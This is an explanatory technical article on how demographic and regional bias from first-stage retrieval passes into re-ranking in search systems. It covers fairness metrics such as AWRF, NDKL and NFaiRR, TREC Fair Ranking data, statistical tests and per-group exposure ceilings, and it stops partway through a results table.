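# Re-ranking and bias inherited from initial retrieval

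## Two-stage search and how bias enters it

Most large search engines and recommendation services produce their results in two stages. In the first stage, a fast program goes through the whole collection and picks a candidate pool of a few dozen or a few hundred documents that might answer the query. In the second, a slower and more accurate model, the re-ranker, reorders the pool, and the user gets the top results. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, traces this design back to at least the 1960s. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) reports that YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest all run versions of it.

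The re-ranker can only reorder the documents that the first stage retrieves. If the first stage under-represents women or articles about Africa, for example, the re-ranker starts from a skewed pool, and it may correct the skew, keep it or make it worse. A skew is not necessarily unfair. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) uses "bias" for a systematic deviation from an intended target and "fairness" for the moral, legal or ethical judgement about how a system treats people. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) gives an example of a useful skew: a search for "ovarian cancer" ought to favour documents about women. But for "how to become CEO", swapping male for female wording in an otherwise identical document ought to change nothing.

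### One query from start to finish

In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) followed a query about sailing through such a system. They searched the English Wikipedia articles of the 2022 Fair Ranking Track, a shared test of search fairness at TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems. The track's queries are keyword lists, so they had a language model turn "Sailing, ocean, sailboat, paddle" into "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats".

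The first stage in *Adaptive Re-Ranking* (2026) is BM25, the standard keyword-matching formula. BM25 adds to a document's score for every query word the document contains. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and an occurrence in a long document counts for less than one in a short document. The constant k1 controls how quickly the gain from repetition levels off, and b controls how much document length matters. The paper uses the usual defaults of 1.2 for k1 and 0.75 for b. An inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, makes BM25 fast enough to search millions of documents.

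BM25's formula does not include geography, but seven of its top ten articles for the sailing query were about American subjects, mostly individual boat models such as the Catalina 275 Sport and the Hunter 33.5. Two more were about Canadian boats, and the remaining one was a general outline of sailing, not specific to any country. The likely reason is that Wikipedia has many short articles on North American production sailboats, and they repeat the words of the query.

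Dense retrieval is the main alternative to keyword matching. A neural network converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for the query. The system scores a document by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, which gives their dot product. A document about yachts can score well for "sailboat" without containing the word. Document embeddings do not depend on the query, so the system computes them in advance. When a query arrives, the system only has to encode it and look for documents with large dot products. Many systems merge the results of keyword and dense retrieval into one pool.

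A typical re-ranker is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the query and the document together as a single input. Every word of the query can then affect how the model processes every word of the document, which makes the score more accurate. However, the model can't compute any scores before it has the query. *CREST* (2025), a paper on searching fault reports at Ericsson, gives this as the reason for confining the cross-encoder to the top candidates. In *Re³Rank*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) found that their own models took 0.26 to 0.93 seconds per query to re-rank 50 candidates on a machine with eight GPUs. At the same rate per document, re-ranking a collection of a million documents would take about 1.5 to 5 hours per query.

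Samuel and colleagues passed BM25's top 500 articles to several re-rankers. The top ten from one of them, Rank1, began with three general articles ("Boating", "Outline of sailing", "Sailboat"), followed by articles on boats from Indonesia, Palau, Portugal and the United States. Only three of the ten were purely American. The articles on the Indonesian and Palauan boats must have been in BM25's 500, below tenth place.

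They also built an "oracle" order from the dataset's relevance labels. Its top ten had four American subjects and six from other countries, including Sweden, Israel and New Zealand. But these labels are loose. An article counts as relevant if a WikiProject, a group of volunteer editors, has tagged it as within its scope, so several articles about individual people count as relevant to a query about types of sailboats. The sailing query is also only one example. Over the full set of queries, the re-rankers barely changed the mix of groups at the top of the first-stage ranking.

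### Kinds of re-ranker

Re-rankers differ in how many documents they process at once. A pointwise re-ranker scores each document separately. MonoT5, for example, outputs "true" or "false" for each query-document pair, and the probability of "true" becomes the score. A listwise re-ranker, such as RankZephyr, takes several candidates in one input and outputs a ranking.

A pointwise score does not depend on where the first stage ranked the document, so the first stage can pass on bias only through its choice of candidates. A listwise model usually receives the candidates in first-stage order, and *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) rates the sensitivity to input order as high for listwise methods and low for pointwise ones. A group that the first stage ranked near the bottom may therefore stay there, even though the listwise model has the information to move it up. A pointwise model has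 no information about the rest of the list, so it cannot balance one group against another.

Re-rankers also differ in whether they write out reasoning before they score. Rank1 does so for every document. ReasonRank, a listwise model, writes one chain of reasoning for several documents at a time, and *ReasonRank* (2025) reports that this makes it 2 to 2.7 times faster than Rank1. Both approaches still take a lot of compute. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) reports that reasoning often takes thousands of tokens per query, and finds that longer reasoning does not substantially improve the ranking.

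Reasoning before scoring tends to make pointwise models rank worse. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models with and without reasoning, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They measured the results with nDCG, a relevance score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to higher positions. On one standard test, the largest model reached 0.737 when it scored directly and 0.701 when it reasoned first. When they trained a smaller model to give its verdict both before and after reasoning, ranking by the earlier verdict gave 0.727 and ranking by the later one gave 0.682. In their explanation, a written argument preserves the yes or no but loses the fine gradations that separate two fairly good documents. Listwise models do not show the same pattern. In one comparison by Yan and colleagues, a listwise model that used generated reasoning to locate relevant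 candidates reached 0.822, against 0.803 for one that used the question alone.

A "reasoning re-ranker" does not always produce written reasoning. Samuel and colleagues count Qwen3-Reranker among their three reasoning models, but Yan and colleagues followed its official prompt and scored each pair by the probability of "yes" against "no", with no written reasoning.

### Where a disparity can arise

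Here, a group is a set of documents or people that share a demographic attribute, such as gender or region. Exposure is the attention a document is likely to receive because of its position. *Fairness in Search Systems* (Fang, Singh and Tao, 2024) cites eye-tracking studies showing that searchers look mostly at the first few results, so counting a group's documents is not enough to measure its exposure. American subjects held places two to six in BM25's sailing list, which gave them far more exposure than five places further down would have.

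The target distribution is the share of exposure that each group should receive under the chosen definition of fairness. The TREC track sets this target by giving equal weight to the groups' shares among the relevant articles and their shares of the world's population. A target based on the relevant articles alone would be different, and a ranking that meets it could still score lower under the track's definition. A disparity is a gap between a group's exposure and its target, and it can enter at five points.

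Bias can enter through the collection being searched. Ekstrand and colleagues cite studies from the 2000s which found that search engines under-indexed Chinese web pages. A retriever cannot return a page that is missing from the index.

Bias can enter through the wording of the query. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) took 4,999 patients' questions in what they call White Mainstream English and automatically rewrote each one three times with features of African American Language. They then searched 112,165 doctors' replies for the one that answered each question. BM25 and all five dense retrievers ranked the right reply lower for the rewritten questions. Some of the drop may come from odd sentences produced by the automatic rewriting rather than from the dialect, but the gap also appeared with several hundred real questions that a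 classifier had identified as African American Language. The bias here disadvantages the people searching rather than the documents, and a re-ranker receives the same wording as the retriever.

In a separate test on political news, Tang and colleagues used a collection with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. Every retriever still favoured articles that matched the query's lean at every depth the researchers checked, down to the top 100, so a balanced collection does not guarantee a balanced pool.

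A first-stage retriever can score two documents differently because of a demographic word that has no bearing on the query. Chen and colleagues tested this with 118 gender-neutral queries and male, female and neutral versions of each document. They swapped internal activations between versions to find which parts of five dense retrievers produced the score differences. The gender signal was already in the input embeddings, and in most of the models a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the last layers passed it on to the final score. The same heads also carried the signal for matching query terms, which suggests that removing the gender signal may damage term matching. All five retrievers are small and fairly old, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in current ones.

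**The pool cutoff.** A cutoff at 500 turns a tiny difference in score into all or nothing: the document in place 500 gets a second chance and the one in place 501 gets none. Hron and colleagues write the loss in a two-stage recommender as a sum that separates this from the re-ranker's mistakes. Let $r^{*}$ be the value to the user of the best item in the whole collection, $\tilde r$ that of the best item in the pool, and $r$ that of the item the system shows. Then

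$$r^{*} - r = (r^{*} - \tilde r) + (\tilde r - r).$$

A perfect re-ranker reduces $\tilde r - r$ to zero but doesn't change the first-stage loss, $r^{*} - \tilde r$. In experiments on Amazon product data, the first stage caused most of the loss when the pool was small, but the re-ranker came to cause most of it as the pool grew. The formula measures usefulness, but the same reasoning applies to fairness toward a group, where the corresponding quantity is group recall, the share of the group's relevant documents that reach the pool.

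The re-ranker's own scores can be biased, so even a perfectly balanced pool can come out of the second stage unbalanced. Rank1 and MonoT5 both learned from MS MARCO, a large set of web questions with passages marked as relevant, and Chen and colleagues list biases in human relevance judgements among the known sources of gender bias in retrieval models. Samuel and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that large language models can show demographic biases when they rank.

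A re-ranker's bias may partly cancel the retriever's bias if it runs in the opposite direction, or compound it if it runs in the same direction. One cannot tell which has happened from the final list alone.

### Three things called re-ranking

Relevance re-ranking uses a model trained only to put relevant documents first. All the re-rankers that Samuel and colleagues tested are of this kind. The training doesn't reward any particular mix of groups, so any effect on a disparity is a by-product, and its direction depends on what caused the disparity. If BM25 ranked the article about the Indonesian boat low because it uses few of the query's words, a re-ranker that is better at matching meaning will move it up. If the re-ranker has the same bias as the retriever, it will rank the article low again.

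Fairness-aware re-ranking also aims at a stated distribution of positions or exposure across groups. Samuel and colleagues mention two well-known forms. FA\*IR, an algorithm by Zehlike and colleagues, guarantees a protected group a minimum representation in the list. Singh and Joachims propose that items receive exposure in proportion to their relevance. Because this kind of re-ranking is meant to shift exposure, whether it helps depends on how close the result comes to the target and how much relevance it loses.

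A re-ranking model or a fairness rule can only reorder the documents retrieved in the first stage. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) includes this limit in its definition of a ranking pipeline, in which no stage may pass on more documents than it received. If the 500 candidates for the sailing query include no article about a Polish sailor, neither can put one in the top ten.

Adaptive re-ranking adds new documents to the pool while it runs, although *Adaptive Re-Ranking* uses the name for a router that chooses which re-ranker to apply and leaves the pool unchanged. After giving the Indonesian boat a high score, a system that widens the pool could search the collection for similar articles that BM25 had missed. This is the only one of the three approaches that can recover documents lost at the cutoff. Whether it helps an under-represented group depends on where it searches,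 since the articles most similar to one about an American production sailboat are probably about other American production sailboats.

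## Measuring what re-ranking changed

To separate the effects of the two stages, one has to score the results twice, once in first-stage order and once after re-ranking. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the queries, including their exact wording. When Samuel and colleagues rewrote the TREC keyword lists as sentences, BM25's nDCG for the top ten rose from 0.247 to 0.540. That is a bigger gain than five of their six re-rankers achieved on the keyword results.
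2. Save the candidate pool for every query, in first-stage order.
3. Score the top of the list before and after re-ranking, at the same cutoff, and keep the difference for each query.
4. Report group recall in the pool separately from the group's exposure in the final list.

The cutoff should be much smaller than the pool. If a re-ranker reorders 500 documents and the score covers all 500, the lists before and after re-ranking contain the same documents in a different order. Samuel and colleagues scored only the top ten of their 500 and reached the same conclusion with the top 20.

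For a query with relevant documents $R$ and candidate pool $P$, the recall of group $g$ is

$$\text{Recall}_g = \frac{|P \cap R \cap g|}{|R \cap g|}.$$

Group recall helps explain why a group has little exposure in the final list. If recall is low, the first stage missed the group's relevant documents. If recall is high, the documents were in the pool but the re-ranker left them near the bottom.

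### The TREC Fair Ranking data

These measurements need a collection with both relevance labels and group labels, such as the one described in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023). It has about 6.5 million Wikipedia articles. Each of the 50 evaluation queries represents a WikiProject whose coordinator is looking for articles to improve, so exposure here means an article's chance of getting an editor's attention. A query has about 55,000 relevant articles on average. A pool of 500 can hold less than 1% of that number, so it makes more sense to compare a group's recall with other groups' recall than with 100%.

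The track scores eight attributes: the region an article is about, the region its sources come from, gender, occupation, the first letter of the title, the age of the article, its popularity and the number of languages it exists in. The overview also describes a label for the age of the article's subject, but the scoring code omits it. The "age" score therefore depends on the article's creation date, not on anyone's age.

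Some group labels are missing. Only 74% of people on Wikidata, the database behind the labels, have a country of citizenship, and the organisers could not easily tell whether some regions have more missing labels than others. Nearly all biographies have a gender label, but about 71% of the articles have none, mostly because they are not biographies. The scoring code treats "unknown" as a separate group, although the overview describes the metric as ignoring articles whose attributes are all unknown. For one query, "unknown" makes up 89% of the gender target, so a re-ranker that moves biographies up or down can change the gender score without changing the balance between women and men.

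For collections without group labels, *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results* (Jänich, 2025) proposes estimating each group's share of the results directly, instead of guessing every document's label and adding up the guesses.

### Exposure and AWRF

Exposure measures give each position a weight that shrinks further down the list. A common choice for rank $i$ is $v_i = 1/\log_2(i+1)$, which gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. A group's share of the exposure in the top $k$ is

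$$e_g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, a_{ig}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i},$$

where $a_{ig}$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. For a document that belongs partly to several groups, it is a fraction.

Suppose three of the top ten documents belong to a group. At ranks 8 to 10, their weights add up to 0.91 out of a total of 4.54, so the group gets 20% of the exposure. If a re-ranker moves them to ranks 1 to 3, their weights add up to 2.13 and the group gets 47%. Counting documents gives 30% in both cases. The TREC track uses a slightly different weight, $1/\log_2 \max(i,2)$, which treats the first two places equally and gives shares of 18% and 50%.

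AWRF compares the exposure shares with the target distribution $t$. In the TREC version,

$$\text{AWRF} = 1 - d_{JS}(e,t), \qquad d_{JS}(e,t) = \tfrac12\sum_g e_g \log_2\frac{e_g}{m_g} + \tfrac12\sum_g t_g \log_2\frac{t_g}{m_g}, \qquad m_g = \frac{e_g+t_g}{2}.$$

The distance $d_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no group in common. A perfectly fair list therefore has an AWRF of 1. Other versions, such as the one in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020), define AWRF as the distance itself, so 0 is the best score. The distance function also varies, as *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) points out, so AWRF scores from two papers may not be comparable.

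For gender and the two regional attributes, the TREC target gives equal weight to the distribution among relevant articles and a background distribution, which is equality for gender and world population for the regional attributes. Only 19% of the collection's gender-labelled biographies are about women, and a target that copied such proportions would reward a system for reproducing Wikipedia's bias. Equal exposure for every group, however, would ignore real differences in relevance. For one query whose relevant articles are nearly all biographies, the resulting target is 41% women and 58% men. The other five attributes have no background distribution, so their targets follow the relevant articles.

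The track calculates the overall AWRF by crossing all eight attributes to form very narrow groups, not by averaging the attribute scores. One group might be articles about South American women writers that have North American sources, a title starting with A to D, and a particular age, popularity and number of languages. Crossing the attributes gives 21 × 21 × 4 × 33 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 groups, or more than 11 million. Ten articles can cover only a handful of them, so almost any top-ten list gets a low overall score. When Rank1 reordered an oracle pool in Samuel and colleagues' tests, its AWRF was about 0.83 on its worst attribute, the region an article is about, but 0.35 overall. Fairness on a single attribute is better judged by that attribute's own score.

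A single ranking has to put some group first, so the track's second task requires 100 rankings per query and averages the exposure over them. The score is the expected exposure loss, $\sum_g (\gamma_g - \gamma^*_g)^2$, where $\gamma_g$ is a group's average exposure and $\gamma^*_g$ is its target. A lower score is better. This measure suits a re-ranker that deliberately varies its results from one search to the next.

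### How the target can reverse the verdict

Whether re-ranking helped the group in the example above depends on the target:

| | Before: ranks 8 to 10 | After: ranks 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten | 30% | 30% |
| Share of exposure | 20% | 47% |
| AWRF with a 30% target | 0.990 | 0.978 |
| AWRF with a 50% target | 0.927 | 0.999 |

With a target of 30%, the group's share starts 10 points too low and ends 17 points too high, so re-ranking made the list less fair. With a target of 50%, the same change reduces the shortfall from 30 points to 3.

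Both targets are defensible. Raj and Ekstrand list strict equality, the groups' shares among content producers, and their shares among producers of relevant documents as possible targets. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, add legal mandates and voluntary commitments. AWRF hardly changed in Samuel and colleagues' experiments, but they warn that it might be less stable under a different target. It is best to choose the target before seeing the results and to publish the exposure shares so that readers can apply another one. Unlike AWRF, the shares also show whether a group has too much or too little exposure.

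### Relevance and the combined score

To see what a change in fairness cost, one also has to measure relevance. If $r_i$ is the relevance of the document at rank $i$, and $r^*_i$ is the relevance at rank $i$ in the best possible order, then

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, r^*_i}.$$

nDCG compares a ranking with the best possible order, which normally draws on every relevant document in the collection. A poor pool can therefore lower nDCG even if the re-ranker makes no mistakes.

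The TREC track multiplies the two scores to get one number for each query, then averages over the queries:

$$M_1 = \text{AWRF} \times \text{nDCG}.$$

A list has to be both relevant and fair to get a high $M_1$, but $M_1$ can rise while fairness falls if nDCG rises by a larger factor than AWRF falls. For example, if nDCG goes from 0.54 to 0.72 and AWRF drops from 0.50 to 0.40, $M_1$ rises from 0.27 to 0.29.

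The track's own results show the same pattern. The winning system beat the runner-up on $M_1$, by 0.363 to 0.325, even though its ranking was less fair. Its AWRF was 0.499, compared with 0.525 for the runner-up, but its nDCG was 0.724, compared with 0.604. Across the 27 submissions, the best nDCG was 40% higher than the worst, while the best AWRF was only 19% higher. Differences in $M_1$ can therefore come mostly from relevance, so a before-and-after comparison should always report nDCG and AWRF separately.

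### Counting groups in the top results

Geyik and colleagues, who worked on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, used a measure that is easier to explain. Let $p_g^k$ be group $g$'s share of the top $k$ candidates. Then

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{p_g^k}{t_g}.$$

A skew of zero means the group is exactly on target, and a negative skew means it has too few places. If men hold 20 of the top 100 places and the target is 40%, their skew is $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. (The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group (the most under-represented), and MaxSkew is the highest (the most over-represented).

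Skew ignores order within the top $k$. In the earlier example, Skew@10 doesn't change because the same three documents from the group are in the top ten before and after re-ranking. Skew@3 does change, but it has no finite value before re-ranking because the group has no documents in the top three.

NDKL avoids having to pick one $k$. It compares the groups' shares with the target after every rank and gives more weight to the early ranks:

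$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)} \sum_g p_g^i \ln\frac{p_g^i}{t_g}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the list, and zero is the best score. In the example with a 50% target, NDKL improves from 0.59 to 0.35 but is still far from zero, although AWRF is almost perfect at 0.999. AWRF adds up exposure over the whole list, so the group's three top places and the other group's seven lower ones nearly balance. NDKL penalises the list for starting with three documents from the same group. Both measures get worse after re-ranking with a 30% target, with NDKL rising from 0.29 to 0.63. NDKL also doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage, so Geyik and colleagues recommend skew for that.

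### Measuring gender from the text

Web passages usually have no gender label, so researchers have counted gendered words instead. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, used lists of 32 words per gender, including "she" and "woman" for female and "he" and "man" for male. In the simpler of their two versions of the measure, a passage's male magnitude $m(d)$ is 1 if it contains any male word and 0 otherwise, and its female magnitude $f(d)$ is defined the same way. The other version adds up the logarithms of the word counts. As written, that formula adds nothing for a word that occurs once and is undefined for a word that doesn't occur, so anyone reusing it should check how the code handles these cases.

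Rank Bias (RaB) is the average difference between the two magnitudes in the top $t$ passages. Average Rank Bias (ARaB) takes the mean of RaB over every cutoff up to $t$:

$$\text{RaB}_t = \frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl[m(d_i)-f(d_i)\bigr], \qquad \text{ARaB}_t = \frac1t\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x.$$

A positive score means the results lean male. If two of four passages have only male words and the other two have no gendered words, RaB is 0.5 in any order, but ARaB is 0.79 if the male passages come first and 0.21 if they come last.

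Neither score corrects for the collection, which may contain more male words than female ones. This matters less in a before-and-after comparison, because both lists come from the same collection. Both scores are also averages over queries, so male-leaning and female-leaning results can cancel out.

Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, measure neutrality instead. If $s_f$ and $s_m$ are the female and male shares of a passage's gendered words, its neutrality is

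$$\omega(d) = 1 - \left|s_f - \tfrac12\right| - \left|s_m - \tfrac12\right|.$$

A passage with six female words and four male ones scores 0.8, and a passage with words of only one gender scores 0. In their experiments, passages with at most one gendered word count as fully neutral. The score for a list, NFaiRR, is its weighted neutrality divided by that of the most neutral order one could make from a fixed background set, usually the candidate pool:

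$$\text{NFaiRR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,\omega(d_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,\omega(d^*_i)},$$

where $d^*_i$ is the passage at rank $i$ in that most neutral order. Because of this denominator, even a heavily gendered pool can get a perfect score if the re-ranker puts its least gendered passages first.

Rekabsaz and colleagues also calculate the average score over random orders of the pool, which helps to separate the two stages. This baseline comes from replacing each $\omega(d_i)$ in the numerator with the pool's mean neutrality. If the re-ranked list scores below the baseline, it favours gendered passages more than a random order would. The first-stage order may also score below the baseline, so a low score after re-ranking does not prove that the re-ranker caused the bias.

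Counting gendered words can miss whom a passage is about. Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, give the example of a nine-year-old patient who comes to a clinic with "his mother", who is worried about "her sons's hair". The male and female words balance, so the passage counts as neutral, although the patient is a boy. The researchers asked language models to label passages as male, female or neutral, and compared these labels with human ones.

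On Grep-BiasIR, a small set of passages written around gender stereotypes, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 91% of the time and the word-count method 57%. On 893 ordinary web passages, the gap was much smaller, with 82% for the best language model and 78% for word counts. These scores make both methods look better than they are, because a program that always answered "neutral" would be right on 71% of the passages. The word-count method also had an easier task, since it only had to tell neutral passages from gendered ones.

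Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On the web passages, the best model scored 0.57 and word counts scored 0.39. But GPT-4o scored only 0.33 with a plain instruction and 0.23 with three examples, so a language model with an unsuitable prompt can do worse than a word list. The human annotators also agreed only moderately with one another. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but checking a sample of the labels by hand is still worthwhile.

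Better labels don't settle which measure to use. NFaiRR gives a list of male-only and female-only passages a score of 0, even if the two genders get equal exposure. Mousavian and colleagues propose a score that counts both neutrality and balance:

$$\text{CWEx} = \alpha\, e_{\text{neutral}} - (1-\alpha)\,|e_{\text{male}} - e_{\text{female}}|.$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to neutral passages. Whether re-ranking appears to improve fairness can also depend on whether we measure neutrality or balance. On Grep-BiasIR, re-ranking BM25's results with a BERT model slightly reduced neutrality, lowering NFaiRR from 0.942 to 0.930, but improved balance, narrowing the gap between male and female exposure from 0.091 to 0.050. The comparison used only 20 queries, so these small changes may not hold more generally.

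### Testing for a difference and for equivalence

A paired t-test takes the before-and-after difference for each query and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. If the result is not significant, re-ranking may still have had an effect that there were too few queries to detect.

To support a claim that nothing important changed, researchers need an equivalence test such as two one-sided tests (TOST). They first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest change that would not matter in practice. One test checks whether an average change of $-\delta$ or lower can be ruled out, and the other checks the same for $+\delta$ or higher. If both can be ruled out at the 5% level, the lists are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the average change lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

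If AWRF falls by 0.02 on average over 50 queries and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the fall is not significant. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.044 to 0.004. The lists are therefore equivalent with a margin of 0.05, but the experiment is inconclusive with a margin of 0.03, because the interval extends past it. A fall can also be significant even though the lists are equivalent. If the average fall is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the fall is almost certainly real but too small to matter under either margin.

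Jänich uses both tests in the same experiment, t-tests to see whether a method changed AWRF and TOST to see whether nDCG stayed the same, because the aim is to improve fairness without losing relevance. Samuel and colleagues use TOST on AWRF to support their finding that re-ranking left fairness unchanged. Because they test many re-rankers, they apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

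Their margin of 0.05 is generous. The average AWRF scores they report, across all re-rankers and first stages, lie between 0.333 and 0.353, so the margin is more than twice as wide as the whole range. In the two-group example with a 30% target, moving a group from 20% to 47% of exposure changed AWRF by only 0.012, which would be well within the margin. Their overall score covers millions of narrow groups and may react differently, but equivalence in AWRF does not guarantee that each group kept its exposure. It is safer to decide how many percentage points of exposure would matter for the group in question and run the equivalence test directly on that group's share.

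## Checking what the candidate pool allows

No re-ranker can give a group more exposure than its documents in the pool allow. The limit depends only on the number of those documents and the position weights, so one can calculate it from the saved pools before testing any re-ranker.

### The exposure ceiling

Suppose the pool contains $m$ documents from a group, and we measure exposure in the top $k$. If one of the group's documents is directly below a document from another group, swapping the two raises the group's exposure, because the higher position has the larger weight. After enough swaps, the group's documents fill the first $m$ places and no further swap can help. The largest share the group can reach is therefore

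$$C(m,k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i} \qquad (m \le k),$$

and a group with $k$ or more documents can reach 100%.

With the logarithmic weights, the total for a top ten is 4.54. A group with one document can get at most 1/4.54 of the exposure, or 22%, and a group with two can get at most 1.63/4.54, or 36%. The TREC track's weights give slightly different ceilings:

| The group's documents in the pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
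|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with $1/\log_2(i+1)$ | 22% | 36% | 47% | 56% | 65% | 73% |
| Ceiling with the TREC weights | 19% | 38% | 50% | 60% | 68% | 75% |

For the TREC query whose target was 41% women, the pool needs at least three articles about women under either set of weights. When the pool limits one group's exposure, it also sets a minimum for the other groups combined. If the sailing pool had only three articles on non-American subjects, American subjects would get at least 53% of the exposure in any top ten.

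AWRF can be high even when the candidate pool keeps a group far below its target exposure. With two groups and a 50% target, a group with only one document in the pool can get at most 22% of the exposure, less than half of its target, but the best possible AWRF is still 0.937. Even if the group has no documents in the pool, AWRF is 0.689.

Varying the ranking from one search to the next doesn't raise the maximum share, because an average of shares that are all below 22% is also below 22%. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) describes exactly which average exposures are possible. The exposures must add up to the total of the position weights, and no $j$ documents may together get more than the sum of the first $j$ weights. If the target exposures for $n$ documents meet these conditions,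 the paper's algorithm finds a mix of at most $n$ rankings that achieves them.

This condition also matters when several groups are scarce. If two groups have one document each, either could get 22%, but together they can get only 36%. A target of 20% for each, or 40% combined, is therefore impossible, even though 20% is below each group's own ceiling. The check should compare the scarce groups' combined target with the ceiling for their combined documents.

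The ceiling has to be calculated for each query and then averaged. Suppose a group has four documents in half of the pools and none in the other half. Using its average of two documents gives a ceiling of 36%, but the true average ceiling is 28%.

### Requiring the documents to be relevant

A re-ranker could reach the ceiling by ranking irrelevant documents at the top, which would help neither the searcher nor, in most cases, the group. If only relevant documents count towards the group's share, the ceiling falls to $C(r,k)$, where $r$ is the number of the group's relevant documents in the pool. The value of $r$ is the group's recall multiplied by the number of its relevant documents in the collection.

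For example, if a group has eight relevant documents in the collection and a recall of 25%, two of them are in the pool. If the pool also contains six irrelevant documents from the group, the group's ceiling is 87% when all eight pooled documents count and 36% when only the two relevant ones do.

Between these two ceilings, extra exposure costs relevance. If documents are simply relevant or irrelevant, and the collection has at least $k$ relevant ones, nDCG@$k$ equals the share of exposure that relevant documents receive. Each percentage point given to irrelevant documents therefore lowers nDCG by 0.01. If the operator of the system insists on an nDCG of at least $q$, the group's share cannot exceed

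$$C(r,k) + (1-q).$$

In the example, requiring an nDCG of 0.9 limits the group to 46%. The best order that meets the requirement reaches 45%. It puts the group's two relevant documents first and second, one of its irrelevant documents fourth, and relevant documents from other groups everywhere else. The formula does not hold for graded relevance. The limit can then be lower if the group's relevant documents are less relevant than those of other groups, because moving them to the top also lowers nDCG. It can be higher if the group's documents are the most relevant.

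Comparing the target with both ceilings helps to locate the problem:

- If the target is above $C(m,k)$, no re-ranker can reach it, and the system needs a different pool.
- If the target is between $C(r,k)$ and $C(m,k)$, a re-ranker can reach it only by promoting irrelevant documents.
- If the target is below $C(r,k)$, the pool has enough relevant documents from the group, and the re-ranker is responsible for any shortfall.

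Missing relevance labels make $r$ too small, so the pool may look worse than it is.

### How many orderings come close

Most orderings fall well short of the ceiling. A group of three documents can occupy 120 combinations of places in a top ten, and its exposure share averages 30% across them. Only 13 combinations give the group 40% or more, and all 13 include first place, because without it the group cannot get more than 34%.

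Jänich counted how many orderings of a list of 100 documents give a group each level of exposure, for groups of 5 to 95 documents. Exposure, measured as the sum of the group's weights, ranged from 0.76 for five documents near the bottom to 20.18 for 95 documents at the top. For each group size the counts formed a bell curve, and adding documents shifted the curve towards higher exposure. Jänich concludes that adding documents from a group raises its exposure much more than moving those already in the list.

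That describes typical orderings reasonably well, but a re-ranker that aims for fairness does not choose a typical one. Moving five documents from the bottom of the list to the top raises their share of exposure from about 4% to 14%, whereas adding five more at the bottom would add less than 4 percentage points. Once the five are at the top, the group's share can exceed 14% only if more of its documents are added. Jänich also notes that documents added at low ranks bring little exposure.

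### Predicting exposure before retrieval

Jänich also tried to predict each group's exposure before the first stage runs. The method assumes that a group will rank well if some of its documents use the query's words often. It has four steps:

1. For each word in the query, score every document in the group by how often it contains the word, giving rarer words more weight.
2. Average the $k$ highest scores for each word. If fewer than $k$ of the group's documents contain the word, count the missing scores as zero.
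3. Multiply each average by the word's weight in the query, and add up the results to get the group's score.
4. Divide each group's score by the total for all groups. The result is its predicted share of exposure.

Jänich tested this on the TREC collections of 2021 and 2022, with 48 and 47 queries, by comparing the predictions with the actual exposure in the top 100. The error was the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence used in AWRF, so 0 means a perfect prediction. The alternatives were older methods for predicting how well a query will perform, or which of several collections will answer it best, applied to each group separately. For BM25 rankings, the average errors were:

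| Attribute | Jänich's predictor | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Region (2021) | 0.245 | 0.413 |
| Continent (2022) | 0.281 | 0.410 |
| Period of the topic | 0.288 | 0.351 |
| Age of the article | 0.176 | 0.230 |
| Number of languages | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| Popularity | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| First letter of the title | 0.134 | 0.141 |

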